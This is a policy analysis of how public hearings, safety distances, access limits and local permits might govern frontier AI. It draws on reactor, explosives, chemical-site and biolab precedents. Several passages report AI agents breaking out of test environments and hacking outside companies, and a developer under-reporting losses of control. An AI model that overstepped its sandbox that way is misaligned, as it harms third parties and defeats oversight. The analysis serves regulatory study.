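Some AI hazards affect particular people or organisations more than others, such as hospitals whose software a model can break into. A rule could give those who depend on the affected systems the right to contest a decision, much as rules based on distance give that right to people who live near a reactor.

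Timing would also be difficult. Developers often replace a model within months, so a 262-day hearing could end after the model is out of use. A hearing tied to public release would come too late for dangers that arise during internal testing.

### Consultation and government access

People can already comment on general AI rules without showing standing. Nearly 1,000 participants contributed to the EU's Code of Practice, for example. But a consultation does not let them question a developer about a particular model, and no one has to rule on their objections.

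The US government has arranged to see some models before release, without involving the public. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) reports that President Trump signed an order on 2 June 2026 directing agencies to design a voluntary framework for this access. Agencies use classified tests of a model's cyber capabilities to set the threshold for a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models meet it, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Developers can then give the government access, with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property, for up to 30 days before they release the model to other "trusted partners".

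By its own terms, the order does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance, as Taft notes in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The White House also denied that it was overseeing AI models and called such oversight "government overreach", according to King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*.

In practice, developers may have less choice. An October 2026 Lawfare analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, describes how the Commerce Department used export controls that June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The company restored them on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

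Some of the test results need to stay secret, but the arrangement has no equivalent of the notice, the contention or the board's written decision. An outside expert can't argue that the tests missed a hazard, and a customer who depends on a model can't argue that the government was wrong to restrict it.

### California's suit against OpenAI

State attorneys general can sue on behalf of the public. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI because its AI agents had broken out of a test environment that July and launched a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names "the People of the State of California" as the plaintiff. It argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them without proper safeguards.

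Bonta also accuses the company of misleading the public about safety. According to Xinhua's account of the complaint in *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. A private person in California has standing to sue over a public nuisance only if it injures them in some special way, but the state can sue because many people share the harm.

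Courts disagree about how far nuisance claims extend. A California appeals court upheld their use against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes, and the companies later settled for $305 million. But Oklahoma's highest court overturned a $465 million nuisance judgment against the opioid maker Johnson & Johnson in 2021. OpenAI says it has strengthened its safeguards since the attack. Its spokesperson said the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified, as Boone reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

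Bonta wants civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000. Misleading statements to many customers could raise the count considerably. A court order requiring OpenAI to change how it tests its models could matter much more, since it could impose conditions much like those in a licence.

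Florida had already sued OpenAI in June 2026 over alleged harms to children and other users of ChatGPT. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* calls it the first state-led lawsuit against the company. Both states acted after the alleged harm began, and each attorney general decided whether to sue. A resident who qualifies for a reactor hearing doesn't need an official to take up the case.

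### Advocates, experts and citizens' assemblies

A public advocate could provide a more reliable challenge. Many US states already have an official who represents customers when a utility asks to raise its prices. The economist Stephen Littlechild found that settlements negotiated with Florida's public counsel accounted for most of the value of the state's utility rate cuts between 1976 and 2002. But electricity customers broadly agree that they want lower bills, while the public disagrees about how much risk to accept for the benefits of AI. So an AI advocate would need a narrow task, such as testing whether the evidence supports a developer's safety claims.

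The advocate could work in secret where necessary. Since 2015, the US court that approves foreign-intelligence surveillance has been able to appoint security-cleared outsiders to argue for privacy in important cases. An advocate in AI cases with similar clearance could examine classified tests and publish as much of the disagreement as security allowed.

Ontario's rules offer a way to choose expert intervenors when nobody lives especially close to the danger. Panels there asked what applicants could contribute and whether they needed the money. California's utility regulator also has companies pay the costs of groups that make a "substantial contribution" to a case, but only afterwards. That is little help to a group that can't pay its experts in the meantime. For AI, developers could pay into a fund in advance, provided they had no say in who received the money.

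Citizens' assemblies avoid the problem of standing by choosing members of the public by lottery and giving them time and expert evidence to discuss a policy. In 2019 British researchers convened two citizens' juries of 18 people each to consider whether an AI system should explain its decisions if this made it less accurate. The jurors mostly preferred accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidney donors with patients, but gave explanations more weight in recruitment and criminal justice. Britain's data-protection regulator used the results in its guidance. In 2024 Belgium convened 60 randomly chosen residents, who sent the EU recommendations on AI.

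The British juries suggest that ordinary people can make careful distinctions about AI. But none of these participants had to decide whether a company should release a particular model, or find flaws in the company's technical evidence. An assembly would be better suited to deciding how much risk is acceptable. An advocate or funded experts could then check whether a model stays within that limit.

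A national assembly would also leave out most of the people whom a global catastrophe could harm. To address this for climate change, the Global Assembly of 2021 used a lottery to choose 100 people from around the world. They presented a declaration at that year's UN climate summit, but no government had to act on it.

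## Safety distances and limits on access

Land-use planning keeps homes, schools and hospitals away from hazardous sites such as chemical plants. The empty land between them protects people even if the operator is careless and they know nothing about the danger. To decide how wide this gap should be, planners need to know how quickly the harm weakens with distance.

### Explosives and the cube-root rule

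The simplest calculation is for stored explosives. The Department of Defense's *Defense Explosives Safety Regulation 6055.09* (2025) uses the formula D = K × W^(1/3), where D is the distance in feet and W is the weight of explosive in pounds. K depends on how much risk the department accepts for the people exposed. The formula uses a cube root because a blast spreads through a volume of air that grows with the cube of the distance.

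For homes near 100,000 pounds of explosives, K is 40. Multiplying that by the cube root of 100,000, about 46.4, gives a minimum distance of about 1,860 feet (566 metres). Eight times as much explosive would need only twice the distance if K stayed the same, but K rises to 50 for the largest stores, so 800,000 pounds would need about 4,640 feet. For stores of less than 30,000 pounds, flying debris matters more than blast, and the usual minimum is 1,250 feet for anything above 450 pounds.

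The choice of K depends on how much damage is acceptable. At K = 6 the blast destroys ordinary buildings and kills people. At K = 18 it can cause damage worth half a building's replacement cost. At K = 40 the damage is about 5 per cent of that cost, and people indoors are unlikely to die, but a small window facing the blast still has an 85 per cent chance of breaking. Quieter public roads need only 60 per cent of the distance required for homes, presumably because drivers pass through quickly.

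### Risk contours around chemical sites

British and Dutch planners also consider how likely an accident is, which the explosives formula leaves out. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) draws three lines around each major chemical site. On the inner line, a typical resident has a 10-in-a-million chance each year of receiving a "dangerous dose" of toxic gas, heat or blast. The chance is 1 in a million on the middle line and 0.3 in a million on the outer one. A dangerous dose causes severe distress to everyone who receives it, puts some in hospital and kills about 1 per cent.

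To estimate the risk at a particular house, analysts roughly multiply the yearly chance of each kind of accident at the site by the chance that it would give someone at the house a dangerous dose, then add up the results. Suppose a tank fails on average once in 10,000 years, and one failure in 20 would send a dangerous dose to the house. The yearly risk from the tank is 1/10,000 × 1/20, or 5 in a million, so the house lies between the inner and middle lines.

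HSE's advice also depends on who would use a proposed building. It does not advise against small factories even in the inner zone, because their workers are generally fit and managers can organise them in an emergency. It advises against ordinary housing in the inner zone, primary schools in the inner and middle zones, and large hospitals in all three. The local planning authority decides and can reject the advice. HSE can ask ministers to take over the case, but rarely does.

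The Netherlands has a firmer limit. Planners may not allow vulnerable buildings where a permanent resident would have more than a one-in-a-million yearly chance of dying in an accident (Neuvel, 2022, *Industrial and environmental safety in the Netherlands through spatial planning and design*). For less vulnerable buildings, this limit is only a guide. Britain's middle line uses the same number, but for the chance of receiving a dangerous dose rather than of dying. *Rituals in Risk Evaluation for Land-Use Planning*, by van Xanten, Pietersen and colleagues, describes how Dutch law also prescribes the software for the calculation, so an operator can't choose whichever model gives the smallest restricted area.

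These lines show individual risk, the yearly chance that a person at a given place is killed or seriously harmed. This risk doesn't depend on how many people live there, so planners also look at societal risk, the yearly chance of an accident that harms at least a given number of people. They plot it as a curve, with the number of deaths along the bottom and the chance of at least that many up the side. A new block of flats can raise this curve even though the lines on the map stay the same.

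One Dutch guideline for chemical plants allows an accident that kills 10 or more people at most once in 100,000 years, and one that kills 100 or more at most once in 10 million years. An accident that kills ten times as many people must therefore be a hundred times less likely. Dutch authorities may approve a project that exceeds the guideline, but according to Neuvel they must explain how they protect the community.

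### Zones around American reactors

US reactors have three safety distances. The owner controls access to an exclusion area immediately around the reactor. A low-population zone surrounds that area, and the NRC wants few enough residents there that responders could evacuate or otherwise protect them. The nearest densely populated centre of more than about 25,000 people must be at least one and a third times as far from the reactor as the zone's outer edge. If that edge is three miles away, the centre must be at least four miles away.

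The applicant calculates the first two distances by assuming a serious accident. For older sites, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Determination of exclusion area, low population zone, and population center distance* requires the applicant to assume that radioactive material escapes from the core, that the containment building leaks at its expected rate, and that local weather carries the material away. A person who spends the first two hours at the edge of the exclusion area must not receive a whole-body dose above 25 rem, roughly a hundred times what people receive from natural sources in a year. The same limit applies to someone who stays at the edge of the low-population zone while the whole cloud passes.

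Licensing rules published in March 2026 make the required distance from towns more flexible. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Population-related considerations*, a site that is too close to a town can still qualify if the NRC accepts an assessment comparing its risks to society with its benefits. The rules keep the 25-rem limit at the edges of the two inner zones.

### Toulouse and West, Texas

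Planners can apply these methods easily to empty land, but many dangerous sites already have neighbours. The AZF fertiliser factory in Toulouse dated from 1924 and stood about 3 kilometres from the centre of a growing city. On 21 September 2001, ammonium nitrate there exploded with the force of 20 to 40 tons of TNT, according to the French Ministry of Sustainable Development's *Explosion in the AZF fertilizer plant*. Santé publique France's *Health Effects of the Explosion at the AZF Plant* reports 30 deaths and several thousand injuries. The blast also damaged about 27,000 homes.

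The American military formula sets a distance of about 1,780 feet (540 metres) between homes and 40 tons of TNT. By the Department of Defense's figures, a large window facing such a blast has about an even chance of breaking 2 kilometres away, so a distance that prevents most deaths can still leave broken glass across much of a city. A 2003 French law lets authorities buy out or expropriate existing homes near the most dangerous plants, which is much more expensive than leaving the land empty from the start.

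The fertiliser company in West, a small town in Texas, opened in 1962 among open fields, with a single house about 250 feet from its boundary. The town had no zoning rules until 1967, and the part of the site where the company stored fertiliser lay outside the town limits. The Chemical Safety Board's *West Fertilizer Company Final Report* (2016) describes how the town gradually "came to" the plant. Residents knew that ammonia might leak but were not very worried about it.

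On 17 April 2013 a fire set off about 30 tons of ammonium nitrate at the site, killing 12 emergency responders and three other people and injuring more than 260. The Chemical Safety Board measured 454 feet from the explosion to an apartment complex, 552 feet to a school for younger children, 629 feet to a nursing home and 1,157 feet to the high school. All four were closer than the minimum distance under military rules, which would have been 1,250 feet even if the fertiliser exploded with only a third of the force of the same weight of high explosive. The explosion came just before eight in the evening, when there were no classes.

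West was not unusual, as 83 per cent of the similar fertiliser stores that the Chemical Safety Board (2016) examined were within a quarter of a mile of a home. HSE tries to stop this problem from growing by ignoring any existing buildings closer to the hazard when it advises on a new one, so that earlier bad decisions are not used to justify more. It also wants councils to watch for developers who split a large project into applications small enough to avoid consultation.

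Something similar can happen after a company releases an AI model. Other companies build products on it, and hospitals or banks come to rely on those products. By the time someone discovers a serious hazard in the model, withdrawing it may also do a lot of harm.

### Harm that does not weaken with distance

Neuvel's figures for an exploding rail tanker of liquefied gas show why safety distances work. Everyone outdoors within 140 metres would die. Between 220 and 330 metres, 2 per cent of people outdoors would die, and beyond 330 metres nobody would. If planners can keep people a few hundred metres away, they don't need to predict exactly how the tanker might fail.

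The Department of Defense makes an exception for rockets and missile motors that could launch themselves. It tells planners to ignore how far these could fly, because no practical safety distance would be long enough.

Software, cyberattacks and contagious diseases can cause harm far from where they originate. A copied AI model works equally well anywhere, so building the data centre in a desert would not protect anyone from the model's misuse. Unlike a tank of chlorine, which can empty only once, a model can keep spreading because each copy can be copied again.

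Cyberattacks spread through network connections, so a factory thousands of miles from an infected office can be in danger if they share a network, even though a shop next door to the office might be safe. In June 2017 attackers hid malicious software, later named NotPetya, in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. It spread through company networks and disabled computers at the Danish shipping firm Maersk, the American drug maker Merck and many other businesses, at an estimated cost of $10 billion.

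A contagious pathogen can become more dangerous as it spreads. If each infected person infects two others, a single case leads to about 1,000 new cases in the tenth round of infection and about a million in the twentieth, unless immunity or precautions slow the spread. Distance can delay the first case in another country, which may give doctors there time to prepare, but it does not make the disease milder.

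These harms still have limits. An attack on one program cannot directly affect computers that don't run it, and a virus eventually runs out of people to infect. But a planner can't define those limits by distance from a site.

### Restricting who may use a model

When distance can't protect people from a model, its developer can try to restrict access by those who might misuse it. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. The company gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software.

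This kind of restriction mainly gives defenders time to repair their software. Epoch AI's June 2026 review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, although its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. If other developers kept to that trend, one of them would have matched Mythos by about November 2026, whatever Anthropic did with its own model, so defenders had only months to make repairs.

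Anthropic made similar capabilities more widely available on 9 June, when it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Its November announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, describes two versions of one underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. For most users, protection now depends on safeguards rather than restricted access, so the safeguards have to work on every dangerous request, including disguised ones.

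Staged release is a gentler version of the same idea. In 2019 OpenAI worried that people would use GPT-2, an early text generator, to produce disinformation. It published a small version in February and larger ones over the following months, then released the full model in November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. The delay gave researchers time to study the smaller versions. But anyone could download the published models, so OpenAI could not have recalled them if strong evidence of misuse had appeared later.

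Restricted access also depends on keeping the model's files secure. A thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards and pass it on to others. Restricting access also leaves outsiders, including insurers, with less evidence to judge the model by.

### Isolating models during tests

A laboratory that studies dangerous viruses may be in the middle of a city because it relies on sealed rooms and filtered air to contain them. Containment can fail for ordinary reasons. In 2007 foot-and-mouth virus escaped from the Pirbright laboratory site in southern England, probably through leaking drains, and infected cattle on nearby farms.

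AI developers can isolate a model by testing it on computers with no internet connection. But in several cases in 2026, including the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, models reached outside systems during tests. Anthropic's September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had left them connected to the internet. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

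Restricting which customers could use these models would not have prevented the incidents, because they happened during testing. A developer therefore needs to control the hazard before a model has any users.

The EPA's worst-case rule lets chemical operators count dikes but not automatic shut-off systems. A similar rule could provide a stricter test of isolation for AI. A developer could count a physical gap between its test computers and any outside network, but not a firewall that someone has to configure correctly. The developer would have to work out what the model could reach if every software barrier failed.

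If barriers would stop one stack of explosives from setting off the next, the Department of Defense lets a site base its safety distance on the single stack that requires the greatest distance. AI developers could similarly divide their test computers into physically separate groups, so that one failure would not expose them all.

Physical isolation makes some tests less realistic. For example, testers can't see how a disconnected agent would behave on live websites. The isolation also ends when the developer releases the model, since many customers want agents that can send email, make purchases and use other companies' systems.

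### Do fewer users mean fewer people at risk?

Distance is useful to regulators because they can measure it before an accident and because increasing it reduces the number of people an accident can hurt. Regulators can also count a model's users in advance, but limiting that number affects the risk in a different way.

Suppose, for illustration, that each user of an AI system has a one-in-10-million chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, and that users act independently. With a million users, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year is 1 − (1 − 10^−7)^1,000,000, or about 9.5 per cent. With 100 users, it is about one in 100,000. Limiting access makes a catastrophe less likely, but if one did happen, it could hurt as many people as before. Vetting could lower the chance further by excluding dangerous users, but the theft of one copy of the system could undo the limit altogether.

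A regulator could instead limit societal risk directly, since that limit does not depend on distance. But if the Dutch guideline for chemical plants were extended to accidents that kill a million people, it would allow at most one every 10^15 years, which is far longer than the age of the universe, and no safety test could show that an AI model met that standard.

For cyberattacks, the closest equivalent to the number of people within a safety distance may be the number of vulnerable systems an attacker can reach. Researchers can estimate part of this number by scanning the internet for software with a known flaw, and it falls as owners install patches. A developer could delay a model's wider release until owners had patched, say, 90 per cent of the systems the scan found. The scan would miss undiscovered flaws and systems inside private networks, though, and some old equipment may never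 receive a patch. Project Glasswing could reduce the number of people exposed if its members fixed widely used software, but limiting its membership would not do so by itself.

Epidemiologists measure the spread of a contagious disease with the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of people each case infects. If R stays below one, an outbreak that starts with one person will infect 1/(1 − R) people on average, including the first. That is two people if R is 0.5, and ten if it is 0.9. Vaccines, ventilation and masks can lower R, but an AI developer controls none of these. No one can measure R for a pathogen that does not yet exist.

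## Local decisions about facilities with global hazards

A city can refuse a building permit for a laboratory that studies dangerous pathogens, or set conditions on its work, but an infection that escaped from the laboratory could spread and kill people worldwide. American officials have faced such decisions since the 1970s. They now face similar ones over data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI models.

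### Recombinant DNA in Cambridge

In 1976 Harvard University planned a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for recombinant DNA research, which places DNA from one organism inside another. Some scientists feared that altered bacteria might escape and cause disease. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, graded these experiments by the containment they needed, from P1 (least dangerous) to P4 (most dangerous).

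Mayor Alfred Vellucci held a public hearing on 23 June. MIT's film of the hearings, *Hypothetical Risk* (1976), shows him telling Harvard's delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet", because most people in the room would not understand scientific abbreviations. After a second hearing on 7 July, the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. It also voted to create a citizens' review board.

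The city manager appointed a board of eight residents, with a heating-oil dealer as chairman. He had decided against a board of supporters and opponents, as he explained in a letter kept by the City of Cambridge (1976). According to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*, the residents heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and concluded unanimously that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than NIH's. Meanwhile, the council had extended the moratorium by four months.

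In February 1977 the council turned almost all of the board's recommendations into law. Even Vellucci, who had wanted a ban, voted in favour. The new rules put laboratory technicians on the committees that oversaw the research and required safety training for workers, according to the National Library of Medicine. They also covered private companies, whereas NIH's rules applied only to institutions it funded.

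GBH's *Fifty years later, Cambridge hearings on gene editing inspire theater production* (2026) credits the hearings with preparing the way for the city's biotechnology industry, so strict local review does not always drive research away. But the hazard turned out to be much smaller than feared, and NIH began relaxing its own rules in 1978. Nobody can tell whether the city's extra safeguards prevented an accident.

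The councillors answered only to Cambridge voters. The Harvard Crimson's opinion article *DNA There Is Time to Think* (1976) urged the review board to call for a national debate and proposed confining all recombinant DNA research to one site for several years. The city had no power to impose either measure or to control work elsewhere. In 1978 a Harvard team took an experiment with the human insulin gene to Porton Down, a British military laboratory, because Harvard had no P4 facility.

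### Boston University's laboratory

Boston University won a $120 million federal grant in 2003 for a biosafety level 4 (BSL-4) laboratory (Katsnelson, 2008, *NIH to re-review Boston biolab*). BSL-4 is the highest level of containment, used for deadly pathogens such as Ebola that often have no treatment. The university chose a site in the South End, a densely populated part of the city next to Roxbury.

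Residents sued over a biosafety lab in Boston's South End, and in October 2006 a federal judge let construction continue while NIH carried out a further environmental review (Jahnke 2006, *Court ruling says Biosafety lab construction may continue*). NIH's draft concluded that the South End was as safe as, or safer than, less populated sites. This result depended partly on which diseases the analysts modelled. Rift Valley fever, for example, also infects livestock, so an escape could do more damage near farms.

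Massachusetts asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to check the draft. In November 2007 the council called the draft "not sound and credible" (FAS's *National Research Council report slams NIH findings on Boston U containment lab*). It said the analysts should have included diseases that spread more easily between people (The Scientist's *NIH botched biolab safety study*), but it did not say whether the South End was a suitable site. That December the state's highest court ruled unanimously that Massachusetts's own environmental approval was deeply flawed (Katsnelson's *Another bump for Boston biolab*).

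Builders finished the $200 million laboratory in September 2008, but most of it stayed closed for years. NIH restarted its analysis, adding SARS and the 1918 influenza virus, and in 2012 found that the risk to the community was negligible. According to Boston University's *NIH: Biosafety Lab Risks Negligible*, the National Research Council considered the new analysis scientifically sound. A federal judge accepted the assessment in 2013. Boston's public health commission approved BSL-4 research in December 2017, and the research began in 2018.

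The residents' challenge therefore led to a much better analysis and a long delay, but the conclusion hardly changed. The city also kept a role in overseeing research at the laboratory. Boston University's *Federal Court Supports NIH Review of Biolab Safety Risks* lists the city's health commission among three bodies that must approve it. In 2022 scientists there combined part of the Omicron variant with an early strain of the Covid-19 virus, with the commission's approval. NIH officials learned of the work only afterwards and asked whether the university should have consulted them.

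The delay in Boston did not stop this kind of research. The same round of federal grants paid for a similar laboratory in Galveston, Texas, which opened in 2008. The University of California, Davis had also competed for a grant, but the Davis city council opposed the plan, and the money went to Boston and Galveston.

### The Kansas livestock laboratory

For decades, federal scientists studied foot-and-mouth disease on Plum Island, off Long Island. The disease rarely affects people, but it spreads rapidly among cattle and pigs, and an outbreak can shut a country out of export markets. The United States has had no cases since 1929, and the government had not permitted research on the live virus on the mainland, according to the National Research Council.

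The Department of Homeland Security considered six sites for a replacement and in January 2009 chose Manhattan, Kansas, in cattle country. The Government Accountability Office doubted the department's analysis of how the virus might spread. Congress ordered a new risk assessment and an independent review, and withheld construction money until both were complete, according to the National Research Council's *Evaluation of a Site-Specific Risk Assessment*.

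The department produced two assessments, and their results were very different:

| | 2010 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance over 50 years | About 70 per cent that an escape would start an outbreak | 0.11 per cent that the virus would escape by accident |
| Rough yearly equivalent | 1 in 42 | 1 in 46,000 |
| Most likely route | Workers carrying the virus out on objects or in their airways | Earthquakes and tornadoes |

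The estimated yearly risk had fallen by a factor of about a thousand in two years. The National Research Council's *Overall Assessment, Findings, and Conclusions* (2012) accepts that a more complete building design may explain some of the fall. The second assessment also used more conventional methods. But the reviewers thought it relied on unrealistically low rates of human error. In at least one case, the analysts assumed with little justification that the laboratory's workers would make several times fewer mistakes than similarly skilled workers elsewhere.

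The analysts had also treated every failure as independent. Suppose two safety systems each fail once in 100 uses. If the failures are independent, both systems fail together once in 10,000 uses. But if a power cut disables both once in 1,000 uses, they fail together at least ten times as often. An AI developer could make the same mistake by multiplying the failure rates of several safeguards that a single trick can defeat.

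Biases also compound in this kind of calculation. If analysts multiply three numbers that are each ten times too low, the answer is a thousand times too low. The National Research Council warned about this but did not calculate a corrected risk. It also thought the assessment exaggerated the danger from earthquakes and tornadoes, partly because the assessment ignored how strongly the designers had built the facility to withstand them.

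The reviewers praised the laboratory's design but said the assessment was an insufficient basis for judging the risks. They had not trusted the 2010 version either, and thought both versions underestimated the danger. Congress eventually funded the laboratory, which formally opened in 2023.

The demand for better analysis of the Kansas laboratory came mainly from Washington. State leaders had competed for the laboratory and its jobs, while ranchers across the country would share the losses from an outbreak. A local decision can be too permissive as well as too strict, because the host community gets most of the benefit and bears only part of the risk.

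### Current US policy on dangerous pathogens

Federal policy now focuses more on what an experiment could produce than on the laboratory's location. In May 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a pathogen more harmful. His order came a day before an earlier oversight policy was due to take effect, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

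The U.S. government published the detailed rules on 20 July 2026 in its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). Agencies may not fund research that could have serious consequences for society and that produces, or has a substantial risk of producing, any of seven outcomes. These include making a pathogen spread more easily, helping it resist vaccines and recreating an extinct one. In less certain cases, the researchers' institution weighs the risks and benefits, and a single independent body advises the funding agency, if possible within 90 days. Violators can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

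Local residents have only a small part in this process. The policy encourages institutions to include community members on their review committees but does not require it. The independent body consists of officials and experts, and no one on it has to represent people in other countries.

The policy does not ban privately funded research, and the U.S. government says a ban would require further legislation. Only institutions that receive federal life-science funding must report risky work they do with other money. The policy exempts purely computational research, such as using AI to design a new biological agent, unless it involves a foreign country or organisation on the government's list of concerns. The rules apply once a funding proposal includes plans to make the agent.

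Scientists disagree about whether the new US rules on high-risk pathogen research are too strict. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long supported tighter controls, thinks they could turn out either too loose or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert, expects them to discourage infectious-disease research as a whole. Both are quoted in an article that Huxiu republished as *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). The article reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 remain on hold, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

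NIH also wants to replace the guidelines that Cambridge built on in 1977. Its draft, *Request for Comment* (2026), would cover all biohazards and any research at an institution that receives NIH money. The comment period closed in October.

### What data-centre permits cover

Local hearings now concern AI data centres much more often than pathogen laboratories. Local opposition delayed or blocked at least 75 American projects worth about $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, roughly matching the total for all of 2025, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026). Shah (2026) reported in *Community Backlash to AI Data Centers Is Growing Across the U.S.* that by July more than 300 local governments had adopted bans or moratoria, and New York's governor had ordered the first statewide pause on very large new centres.

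Local governments mainly control the land and the building. The AI Now Institute's *Zoning & Land Use* explains that they can keep data centres out of certain districts or refuse exceptions to height and distance rules. According to the Nashville Scene, a Nashville proposal would have banned centres larger than 500,000 square feet and restricted medium and large ones to industrial areas. At a hearing in Charlotte, North Carolina, residents asked for health studies and for cooling systems that reuse water (WFDD, 2026). State regulators usually decide who pays for new power lines.

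Local officials sometimes approve data centres despite public opposition. In Coweta County, Georgia, they voted 3–2 for a data centre of 4.9 million square feet, although more than 8,000 people had joined a Facebook group against it. In Colorado Springs, more than 100 people spoke against a project and 15 supported it, but the planning commission voted 6–2 to proceed, according to Common Dreams' *Finding Hope in Community Pushback Against Data Centers*. By contrast, *Oakland versus AI Goliath* (Lansing, 2026) reported that Oakland's council voted unanimously in November 2026 to extend its moratorium until October 2027.

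### Do opponents raise risks from the models?

Most opponents of data centres object to the effects on their area. Koyama, Chen and Saxena (2026), in *The Infrastructure Divide*, used a language model to classify 798 Reddit posts about data centres and grouped the 243 that opposed them. About 43 per cent of these were mainly about water and electricity, and 34 per cent were about secrecy and disputed approvals. Political opposition, such as calls for a national pause, made up 13 per cent, and 8 per cent were about who would benefit and who would pay. No group was mainly about dangers from AI models.

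The method could have missed less common worries because Koyama and colleagues grouped short explanations that the language model had written for each post, and their instructions to the model specifically mentioned resources, costs and health. Still, a national survey reported in Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (2026) had similar results. Half of opponents mentioned resource use and 16 per cent mentioned pollution. Negative views of AI were a less common reason.

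Opponents also have a practical reason to talk about water, since a planning board can act on it. American nuclear law has similarly encouraged opponents of reactors to argue about economics rather than safety. Only the federal government may regulate radiation safety, but in 1983 the Supreme Court let California block new reactors for economic reasons. Testimony at a hearing may therefore understate how much people worry about AI. But Reddit users and survey respondents had no board to persuade, so this incentive probably doesn't explain most of the pattern.

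Some residents object to AI itself. At a July 2026 hearing in Lexington, Kentucky, one speaker complained that AI took people's ideas and art and sent the profits to a few billionaires (WEKU, 2026). The planning commission then tightened its proposed zoning rules for data centres. These rules could affect where a company builds, but not what its models can do. In Montgomery County, Maryland, Scharff (2026) told the council that nobody yet knew how useful AI would be, but his main concerns were energy, water, health and farmland.

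Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez drew the clearest link between data centres and catastrophic AI risk in March 2026, when they proposed a national halt to data-centre construction until Congress passes safeguards for AI. Sanders called AI a threat to the existence of the human race (NOTUS's *Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez Want to Halt Data Center Production*). The bill had little chance of passing, according to Fortune's *Bernie Sanders and AOC launch bill to ban new data center construction* (2026).

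### Can local vetoes stand in for global consent?

Nobody has asked the world's population whether it accepts the risks of frontier AI. Local vetoes might partly make up for this. Developers need enormous data centres, so enough refusals could slow them down and give governments time to act. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez make a similar case for their national pause, which they say would "give democracy a chance to catch up" (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). Local refusals could protect people elsewhere even if the residents who refuse don't care about them.

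But a developer needs only a few places to agree. Suppose 30 towns could host a data centre and each has a 90 per cent chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that all 30 refuse is 0.9^30, or about 4 per cent, so the developer has about a 96 per cent chance of finding a site. Real refusals are not independent, because campaigners learn from one another, and Data Center Watch counts active opposition groups in 49 states. Widespread refusal is therefore more likely than this calculation suggests. However, developers can also go abroad. OpenAI and its partners are building a large site in Abu Dhabi, where residents have no comparable local veto.

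A developer can also meet neighbours' demands without making its models safer. A developer that recycles its cooling water, pays for its own power plant and builds a wall against the noise removes most of the usual objections and can still train the same model. At a pathogen laboratory, however, better air filters and staff training protect both the neighbours and everyone else.

Critics of local control reply that refusals push unwanted buildings onto communities with less power to resist. Liu (2026) argues in *"Local control" of data centers is a Big Tech con* that underfunded local governments are no match for data-centre developers. In Bessemer, a mostly Black city in Alabama, officials recommended changing the zoning rules for a huge data centre despite overwhelming public opposition, according to Inside Climate News' *An Alabama City Recommends Changing Its Laws*. An opponent of the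 Boston laboratory made a similar complaint in HuffPost, writing that the nearest neighbourhoods were among the city's poorer ones, although many wealthier suburbs had more isolated land.

These cases do not prove that one community's refusal caused another's burden. A company may choose a poor area because land there is cheap or a power line is nearby. But if a data centre does move, its noise and demand for water move with it, so a richer town can protect its own residents from them by refusing. The risk from the data centre's models stays the same for everyone, including people in other countries, unless the refusal also delays or changes the models.

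## Duties to warn and consult other countries

People abroad cannot vote on a town's data centre, but international law gives their governments some protection. A state must take care that activities on its territory do not cause significant harm in another state (transboundary harm). Before starting some projects, it must also warn the other state and discuss the plans with it. These duties are easiest to apply when a government can tell beforehand which countries are at risk.

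### The rule against harming other countries

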